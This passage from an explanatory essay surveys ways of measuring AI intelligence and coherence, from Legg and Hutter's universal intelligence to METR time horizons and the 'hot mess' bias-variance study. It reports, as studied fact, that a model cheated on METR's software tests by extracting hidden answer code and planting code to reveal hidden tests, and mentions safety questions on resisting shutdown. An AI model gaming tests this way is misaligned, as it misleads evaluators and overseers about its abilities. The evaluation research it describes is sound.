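The similarity results have a comparable weakness. A penguin is like a chicken because both are birds, and like a whale because both live in the sea. Two people could know the same facts about penguins and differ only in which resemblance they thought of first, so the clusters don't necessarily correspond to different meanings. This distinction hardly matters for a survey of coherence, because if one rater thinks first of goals and another of self-sabotage, their lists will diverge even if they have the same concept.

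Participants were also bad at noticing the variation. Marti and colleagues asked them to guess how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. They guessed about two-thirds over most of the range of actual agreement, and most believed they were in the majority even when almost nobody agreed with them. People who argue about whether superintelligent machines will be coherent may make the same mistake, each assuming that the others use "coherent" in the same sense.

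### A shared concept or a shared stereotype?

If people differ this much about finches, why did the raters agree about intelligence? They could hardly have relied on a standard definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as the ability to solve hard problems, and the *World Book Encyclopedia* as the ability to adapt to the environment. Edwin Boring, another psychologist, defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

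Legg and Hutter think many of the different definitions of intelligence express the same idea in different words, with three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it helps the agent succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these features into one definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Learning and understanding are implicit in this definition because an agent needs them to succeed in so many environments.

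The definitions do overlap, but this summary is closer to how AI researchers use the word "intelligence" than to how psychologists do. The word "goal" appears in nine of the 18 definitions from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own, but in only two of the 35 from psychologists.

The summary also conflicts with the survey's question, which left out how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. An agent that constantly sabotages itself will achieve fewer goals, which makes it less intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition. Some of what counts as incoherence in the hot mess hypothesis would then also count as a lack of intelligence, so intelligence and coherence would tend to rise together.

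People can agree on a ranking without agreeing on a definition. A human, a dog and an ant rank in that order whether you judge them by abstract thought or by the difficulty of the problems they can solve. In familiar animals, most of the abilities that people call intelligence occur together, so raters with different concepts of intelligence would produce similar rankings. But a chess program solves very hard problems and can't adapt to anything outside chess, so Minsky's definition and the encyclopedia's would rank it very differently.

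The raters may also have shared a stereotype, such as a ranking that runs from plants through insects and mammals to people. Even a crude ranking can produce high agreement. If 60 entities fall into four equal groups, and two raters agree completely on the order of the groups but order the 15 entities within each group at random, their rank correlation will still be about 0.94 on average. Raters can therefore correlate highly across the whole list without agreeing at all about which of two mammals, or which of two companies, is smarter.

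Agreement seems to have weakened for language models, which had no traditional place on such a ladder in 2023. The raters split over whether GPT-3 belonged above the oak tree. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the raters agreed partly because most of the entities were easy to order. A better test of whether they share a concept of intelligence would use entities on which the definitions conflict, such as chess programs, ant colonies and language models.

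## How can intelligence be given a number?

Verbal definitions of intelligence can conflict on how to rank a brilliant chess program against a simple learner that copes with many easy tasks. A formula can rank them. Researchers have proposed formulas based on reward, improbability or speed of learning, while people who evaluate AI models mostly use scores from large collections of tasks. All of these measures depend on choices that the mathematics doesn't settle, and some of those choices can reverse a ranking or multiply a score by more than twenty.

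### Reward in every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns that definition into a formula. An agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this framework, because whoever designs the environment decides what earns reward.

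Let $V_\mu^\pi$ be the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Universal intelligence is a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length has no such short program. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

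There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter justify giving simple ones more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the data. They note that IQ tests reward the same preference. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

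Here is the sum for a toy world with only three environments and invented numbers:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alternating between the buttons pays | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Winning at chess pays | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The learner scores $0.225+0.05+0.0001\approx0.275$. The chess program scores only $0.025+0.006+0.001\approx0.032$, because perfect chess adds just 0.001. Legg and Hutter also rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, below an agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one. They don't know where humans would rank. Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses, so they wonder whether people would score much higher than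 some machine-learning algorithms.

Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating random programs, using each as an environment, and weighting the agent's results by program length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a prototype of this test and tried it on several artificial agents.

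### Changing the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the formula needs a *reference machine*, a particular universal computer on which the programs run. Switching to another machine changes the length of the shortest program for any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. Even a 10-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

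If the toy world uses a machine with a built-in instruction for chess, chess has a complexity of 1 bit, while the button games take 6 and 8 bits. The learner's score falls to 0.067 and the chess program's rises to 0.502, so the chess program now ranks as more intelligent even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be without that restriction. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence when measured with its own reference machine.

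One of their proofs constructs an environment where AIXI's first action, whatever it is, leads to no reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight. Under that weighting, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards.

Another proof keeps the measure the same but changes the reference machine that AIXI uses to form its expectations. AIXI starts out believing that the world will probably behave normally while it follows some arbitrary policy, but will stop all reward forever if it ever deviates. As long as AIXI expects a little reward from the policy, it never deviates, so it never learns that deviating wouldn't stop the reward. If the policy is bad enough, AIXI's intelligence, measured with an ordinary reference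 machine, comes arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any policy that a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", scores close to the maximum on some reference machine.

Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural. But ruling them out requires a definition of a natural machine, and they report that the best attempt to find one had failed. Accepting only machines with short translators to and from a standard one would still require someone to choose the standard. *Universal Intelligence* lists objectivity among its measure's virtues, but eight years later Hutter and Leike called the measure "entirely subjective".

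The weights also face a more basic objection. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, it's unclear why success in a simple environment should count for more than in a complicated one.

The measure also assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. Leike and Hutter note that the lowest possible score is as hard to get as the highest, since the lowest belongs to a version of AIXI that tries to minimise reward. That agent plans as well as AIXI but scores lower than an agent that acts at random. This is awkward for the risk argument, which is about machines whose goals differ from the ones their makers reward. Such a machine would score highly only while collecting reward suited its own goal.

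### Counting improbability in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from what an agent brings about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, asks how unlikely it is that chance alone would produce an outcome that the agent likes at least as much. If all outcomes are equally likely by chance, its *optimisation power* is

$$-\log_2\frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

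Ten light switches have 1,024 possible settings. If a robot reaches the setting it ranks first, only one in 1,024 is at least as good, so it has shown 10 bits of optimisation power. Reaching the setting it ranks 32nd would show 5 bits.

A second robot with exactly the opposite tastes might end up at the same setting, which is the worst one for it. Every setting is at least as good, so its score is 0. Observers who don't know what a robot wants therefore can't tell whether it scored 10 bits or 0. They could even give a high score to random coin tosses. Any sequence of 30 tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, so someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and scored 30 bits by getting it.

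Yudkowsky's answer is to use some of the evidence to infer what the mind wants and how powerful it is, and then to predict further outcomes. Assuming a mind exists has to improve the predictions enough to justify the added complexity. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, since "it always lands heads" predicts the tosses just as well without assuming a mind. The test makes sense, but it means nobody can measure an entity's optimisation power before working out its goals. If those goals are unclear or contradictory, as they would be for a hot mess, there may be no preference order to use.

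The number also depends on what would have happened by chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* represents this with a default distribution over outcomes, which can describe what happens if the agent does nothing. If the switches returned to the robot's favourite setting by themselves half the time, reaching it would count as only 1 bit of optimisation.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post also pointed out that the measure ignores the number of attempts. A robot that tries all 1,024 settings gets the same 10 bits as one that works out the answer immediately. Another asked how the measure differs from wealth or power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't equate intelligence with bits in a single domain. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so a score would also need measures of efficiency and breadth. He concedes that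 for most real problems nobody can calculate even the bits exactly.

### How efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes efficiency the centre of his definition. He argues that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can buy it, either by building in knowledge of a task or by supplying more training data. On his account, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified form:

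$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over tasks of }\ \frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

*Priors* are what the system knows before it starts. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much the task demands beyond what the system's experience covers. If two programs each start with 1 unit of priors and reach the same skill at a card game, but one needs 1 unit of experience and the other 9, the first scores five times as high.

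Chollet's full formula defines these quantities through the lengths of programs, as universal intelligence does, so nobody can compute it exactly either. It also requires someone to choose the tasks and their weights. Chollet accepts this and limits his proposal to the range of tasks that humans can handle. That limit is sensible for comparing AI with people, but it excludes abilities that humans lack and other animals, such as octopuses, have.

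His practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules rely on knowledge that Chollet thinks almost everyone has, such as counting and the idea that objects persist. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved. ARC doesn't measure priors or experience, but is meant to hold them constant by giving every test-taker unfamiliar rules. This works less well if a developer trains a model on a huge number of similar puzzles. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover.

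### One score from many abilities

Psychologists addressed a similar problem with people by giving them many different tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) applies this approach to AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The total score is divided equally among ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' leading classification of human mental abilities. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

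GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Weighting all ten abilities equally hides how serious this gap might be. If storing memories made up half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest, GPT-5's score would fall to about 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a total can conceal a crippling weakness.

A single total score makes more sense for people than for AI models, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the factor these tests share *g*. A person who excelled at mathematics but couldn't form new memories would have a medical condition, whereas this profile was normal among AI models in 2025. A framework based on how human abilities vary may therefore not suit AI models.

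The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, doesn't fix the weights in advance. It borrows a statistical model from educational testing that gives each AI model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$ that shows how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

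A computer searches for the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models don't all have to take the same tests. If an old model and an intermediate one share a benchmark, and the intermediate one shares another with a new model, the index can compare the old model with the new one.

Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores fix the size of a unit, as the freezing and boiling points of water do on the Celsius scale. Zero doesn't mean "no intelligence", so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more intelligent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch also assumes that one number can explain a model's results on every benchmark, and the index covers only abilities for which someone has built a benchmark.

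People still draw important conclusions from the index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a report on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Judging partly by the index, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The choice of models affects this estimate too. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 once the data included recent models that Anthropic used only internally.

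### Task length in human hours

METR's best-known measure rates AI models in a familiar unit, the time that tasks take people. METR records how long human testers take to complete a set of software tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works on them.

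METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. In the version from Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a model with horizon $h$ completes a task of human length $t$ with probability

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $\beta$ says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, a model completes 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. On the same curve it reaches 80% reliability at about 24 minutes and 99% at about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

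The curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a horizon that doubles at a steady rate doesn't necessarily mean that models are improving at a steady rate.

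The test also no longer has enough hard tasks for the best models. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks in its new suite. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether progress had really sped up.

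Then a model cheated too often for METR to score it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it planted code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the results of three ways to count such attempts:

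| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The standard rule suits measuring how much work a model can do without cheating. But the risk argument is about machines that achieve their goals by whatever means work, and finding a flaw in a test is an ability of that kind. Counting a cheat as a success still overstates what the model can do, because a model that steals the answer to a 20-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 20 hours of work. METR adds that the prompts in the test software can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend only on the model.

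Even a well-measured horizon covers only a narrow kind of work. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check, while real workplace tasks often depend on other people and may have no agreed end. When METR had people judge a model's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, performance fell substantially. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the charts greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

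METR has been widening its tests in response. In September, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, which included competing to speed up the training of a small language model and assessing conceptual arguments. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

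METR has also tried measuring AI ability in dollars instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily, and the estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about three hours on METR's software tasks, made no real progress on this task.

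### Cheap stand-ins

Studies of coherence often only need to rank similar entities by intelligence, and the easily measured proxies that Sohl-Dickstein suggested may be good enough for that.

For AI models, he suggested parameter count (how many numbers training adjusts) or training compute (how much arithmetic training took). Within a family of models that differ only in size, larger ones usually perform better, and Hägele and colleagues use size as their measure of intelligence within a family in their experiments on errors. Between families, a larger model can perform worse. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) compared two DeepMind language models, Gopher with 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla with 70 billion. Chinchilla trained on much more text, so their training compute was about the same. Chinchilla did better on most tests, so neither parameter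 count nor training compute ranked the two correctly.

For animals, the usual stand-in is the *encephalization quotient*, an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass typical of a mammal its size. In one standard version, with both masses in grams,

$$EQ=\frac{\text{brain mass}}{0.12\times(\text{body mass})^{2/3}}$$

A person with a 1,350-gram brain and a 65-kilogram body has a quotient of about 7. Gaining 20 kilograms would lower it to about 5.8, because the formula depends heavily on body size. The quotient isn't clearly the best measure even for other primates. Deaner and colleagues (2007) compared primates' performance on mental tests and gave the result in their title, *Overall Brain Size, and Not Encephalization Quotient, Best Predicts Cognitive Ability Across Non-Human Primates*.

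IQ, the proxy used for human intelligence, has the best record of predicting performance on other mental tests, but it only describes a person's position relative to a population. An IQ of 130 means two standard deviations above the average for people of the same age. IQ has no meaning for a dolphin or a language model unless someone compares their performance with that of human test-takers, and even then the model may have seen the questions in training.

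Nobody can say whether a dolphin with an encephalization quotient of 4 is more intelligent than a model with 70 billion parameters, or how either compares with a person whose IQ is 120. Ranking each within its own kind doesn't help, since the cleverest of ten shrews and the cleverest of ten apes would both come first. Converting between the scales would require a measure that already worked for dolphins, models and people, much as checking a thermometer required one that people already trusted.

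In principle, universal intelligence applies to a dolphin, a person and a language model. But they perceive different things and act in different ways, so researchers would have to build a separate version of each task for each of them and then decide whether the versions were equally hard. For now, researchers can use stand-in measures of intelligence to test whether coherence falls as intelligence rises among language models or among mammals, but not whether AI models are less coherent than equally intelligent animals, which is what the raters in Sohl-Dickstein's survey believed.

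## Can coherence be measured by whether a model repeats its mistakes?

To test whether coherence falls as language models become more intelligent, researchers also need a measure of coherence that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. In a footnote to his blog post, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested using the statistical distinction between *bias*, a consistent departure from the target, and *variance*, the scatter between attempts. When an AI system does something people don't want, the failure is due to bias if the system reliably does the same wrong thing, and to variance if it does something different each time. He thinks the risk argument assumes that bias will account for most of a superintelligent AI's failures, whereas the hot mess hypothesis predicts that variance will.

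In January 2026, Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, turned this idea into experiments. They gave AI models the same tasks many times and calculated what share of the error came from variance, which they now call *error-incoherence*. Unlike the 2023 survey, this method needs no human judges. But the score can go up when a model gets better at a task, which makes it hard to interpret.

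### Splitting an error in two

Suppose a kitchen scale weighs a 100-gram block twice and reads 102 grams, then 104. The average reading is 3 grams too high, which is the bias. Each reading is 1 gram away from that average, so the variance is 1. The average squared error is $(2^2+4^2)/2=10$, which equals the squared bias (9) plus the variance (1). The same split works for any set of readings:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

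Statisticians usually use this split to study a training method, by training many models on slightly different data and seeing how much their predictions differ. Hägele and colleagues instead give one trained model the same task repeatedly. Its answers vary because it picks each piece of text at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. On the multiple-choice tests, they also vary the worked examples that come before the question.

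They then add up the variance over all the questions and divide it by the total error:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

A score of 0 means that all the error is bias, and a score of 1 means that it is all variance.

Multiple-choice answers have to become numbers before anyone can split their errors. In the simplest version, which uses a measure of error called the Brier score, the right answer is a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for every other option. Write this list as $y$, the model's answer on one attempt as $f$, and its average answer as $\hat f$. The error is the squared distance between the lists:

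$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\lVert y-\hat f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat f-f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A is correct, so $y=(1,0)$. A model that always picks B has an average answer of $(0,1)$. Its squared bias is 2 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0.

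A better model picks A 90% of the time and B the other 10%, so its average answer is $(0.9,0.1)$. The squared bias is $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$. The squared distance from the average is 0.02 when it picks A and 1.62 when it picks B, so the variance is $0.9\times0.02+0.1\times1.62=0.18$. Its error-incoherence is $0.18/0.20=0.9$.

More generally, if a model picks a single wrong option with probability $e$, its squared bias is $2e^2$ and its variance is $2e(1-e)$. The error-incoherence is then

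$$\frac{2e(1-e)}{2e}=1-e$$

On a question like this, error-incoherence is the same as accuracy. A model that guesses at random among four options has an error-incoherence of only 0.5, although its answers are about as inconsistent as possible.

A whole test can include questions that a model always gets wrong in the same way, which add bias but no variance. Suppose a test has 100 two-option questions. A model always gets 40 right, gets 50 right 90% of the time, and always gets 10 wrong. The 10 it always gets wrong contribute an error of 20, all of it bias. The 50 it sometimes gets wrong contribute an error of 10, of which 9 is variance. The total error is 30, so the error-incoherence is $9/30=0.3$.

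If an improved model also gets the ten hard questions right 90% of the time, its total error falls to 12, but 10.8 of that is variance, so its score rises to 0.9. If the improved model instead always gets the 50 shaky questions right but still always fails the ten hard ones, its score falls to 0. Both changes make the model more accurate, so whether progress raises or lowers error-incoherence depends on which mistakes disappear first.

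### The version in the main results

For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main results use cross-entropy instead of squared distance. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct option. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would make every error negative.) With the sign restored, the split is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_c y[c]\log f[c]\Big]}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

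where $c$ runs over the options. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The average $\bar f$ is a geometric one: you average the logarithms of the probabilities for each option, convert back, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.9 on one attempt and 0.1 on the next. The geometric average is 0.5 for each option. The bias term is 0.69, the variance is 0.51, and the error-incoherence is 0.42.

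The KL version behaves oddly when a model simply names an option. The options it doesn't name get a probability of zero, which has an infinite logarithm, so the team adds a trillionth to each probability. The scores for a two-option question then work out as follows:

| How often the model picks the correct option | Brier version | KL version |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.67 |
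| 60% of the time | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 90% of the time | 0.90 | 1.00 |

When a model's most common answer is correct, the KL version counts nearly all of its remaining error as variance. Hägele and colleagues reduced this effect for the Anthropic and OpenAI models by asking for a probability for each option, which also let the models express uncertainty. They report that the Brier and KL versions show the same general patterns.

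They also tried a version that scores each answer only as right or wrong. When a model's usual answer to a question is wrong, variation reduces the error instead of adding to it, so the variances can't simply be added up over a test. For this version they report bias and variance but not error-incoherence.

### Models, tasks and repeated attempts

The team tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba with up to 32 billion parameters. All can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Several were among the leading models when the team did the research in the summer of 2025, but companies have since released much stronger ones.

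The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each model answered each question at least 30 times, usually with ten different sets of worked examples and three attempts per set. The team tested o3-mini on GPQA and found that 30 attempts were enough for stable averages over the whole test, though not necessarily for individual questions.

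The programming tasks came from SWE-bench, where models try to fix real problems in software projects. Each of the 500 tasks comes with automatic tests, and the team recorded which tests the model's code passed on each of 30 runs. The error for a test is the share of runs that fail it. If the code passes a test on 80% of runs, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so that test's error-incoherence is 0.8. As with the two-option question, the error-incoherence of a single test equals the success rate.

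The safety questions covered topics such as whether the model would resist being shut down or accept changes to its training objective. Some versions were multiple-choice, and researchers had marked one option as desirable. Other versions were open-ended and had no target answer, so the team could not measure bias. Instead, they used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured only how far apart the lists were.

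### Longer reasoning goes with more variable errors

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's work on GPQA, on SWE-bench (where length means the number of actions) and on the safety questions that showed a noticeable trend. The team sorted questions by how much reasoning a model wrote on average, split them into equal groups, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at any given length, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

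The models' answers varied more when tasks were harder. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thinks this is trivially obvious, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But more mistakes don't have to mean more variance. A student who has misunderstood negative numbers will make more mistakes on a harder algebra test, and will make the same ones if she takes it again.

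Longer reasoning may still be a sign of a difficult question rather than a cause of inconsistency. To test this, the team compared each model's attempts at the same question. They split the answers to each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less, and split SWE-bench attempts the same way by number of actions. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had substantially higher error-incoherence. Both groups covered the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the inconsistency, since a model may also write more on attempts where its reasoning happens to become confused.

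With a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, models became more accurate, and all except Sonnet 4 became slightly more consistent in their errors. The paper suggests that a larger budget gives a model more chances to correct mistakes. The team looked for signs of this by counting how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning. They found no clear relationship between that count and error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU error-incoherence was higher when "Wait" appeared more often.

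Hägele and colleagues' general explanation, which they didn't test, is that small random deviations build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. They also argue that a language model moves through a huge space of possible states, and that almost no systems of this kind optimise for a fixed goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* answers this second argument well by pointing out that almost no such systems produce grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. The rarity of a behaviour among all possible systems is therefore weak evidence about whether training aimed at that behaviour will produce it.

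### Larger models gave mixed results

The hot mess hypothesis is about intelligence, so the results for model size matter more to it than those for reasoning length. The team used size as a rough proxy for intelligence within the Qwen3 family and grouped the MMLU questions by how much reasoning the largest model wrote for each. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the team describes the trend as noisy.

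Error-incoherence can rise even when a larger model's answers vary less. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, and a large one has 0.25 and 0.4. The large model has less of both, so total error fell from 1 to 0.65. But error-incoherence rose from 0.5 to about 0.62, because bias fell more than variance. This is roughly what happened on the hardest questions.

The fall in error-incoherence on easy questions may also have another explanation. The calculation assumes that the answer key is always right. If a few answers in the key are wrong, a capable model will give the correct answer to those questions every time, and its "errors" will count as pure bias. As a model makes fewer real mistakes, these questions would make up a growing share of its errors, which could lower error-incoherence on easy questions without any change in how the model fails.

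Results for two other families of open models were similar but not uniform. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Google's Gemma3 but not for Meta's Llama3. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups, and dismisses Qwen3's upward slopes as noise. The critic first claimed that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, but softened the claim after a commenter objected. The critique also accuses the "Hot Mess" abstract of selective emphasis for saying that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings" when most settings showed no change or the opposite.

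The abstract also says that the effect of model size depends on the experiment, and Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent" in their revised blog post. That is a fair summary, but an inconsistent relationship gives little support to the hot mess hypothesis.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) weakens the case further. It reanalysed the raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend. This fits the arithmetic above, because a model that goes from 60% to 90% correct on a two-option question gives the same answer more often, so most measures of consistency will go up. Its error-incoherence also rises in the Brier version and stays at its maximum in the KL version.

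### A model that imitates an optimiser

The strongest trend with size came from an artificial task. The team wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a smooth, stretched bowl by taking small steps downhill. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained networks built like language models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the program's next step. They then had each network take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points, and measured where it ended up.

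Larger networks got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

This variance differs from that on the other tasks because it comes from the different starting points. Each network always chose its most probable output, so a second run from the same starting point would have followed the same path. The variance is a reasonable measure of how dependably a network reaches its target, but it doesn't show whether the network repeats its mistakes.

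*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises a different problem, which is that the small networks consistently missed the bottom because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they had a different goal. A commenter replies that the faster fall in bias is still evidence that models learn the right target first, and that the open question is how strong this evidence is. It seems weak, because every training example came from a program that headed for the correct target, so a network had no other goal to learn.

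### Averaging several attempts

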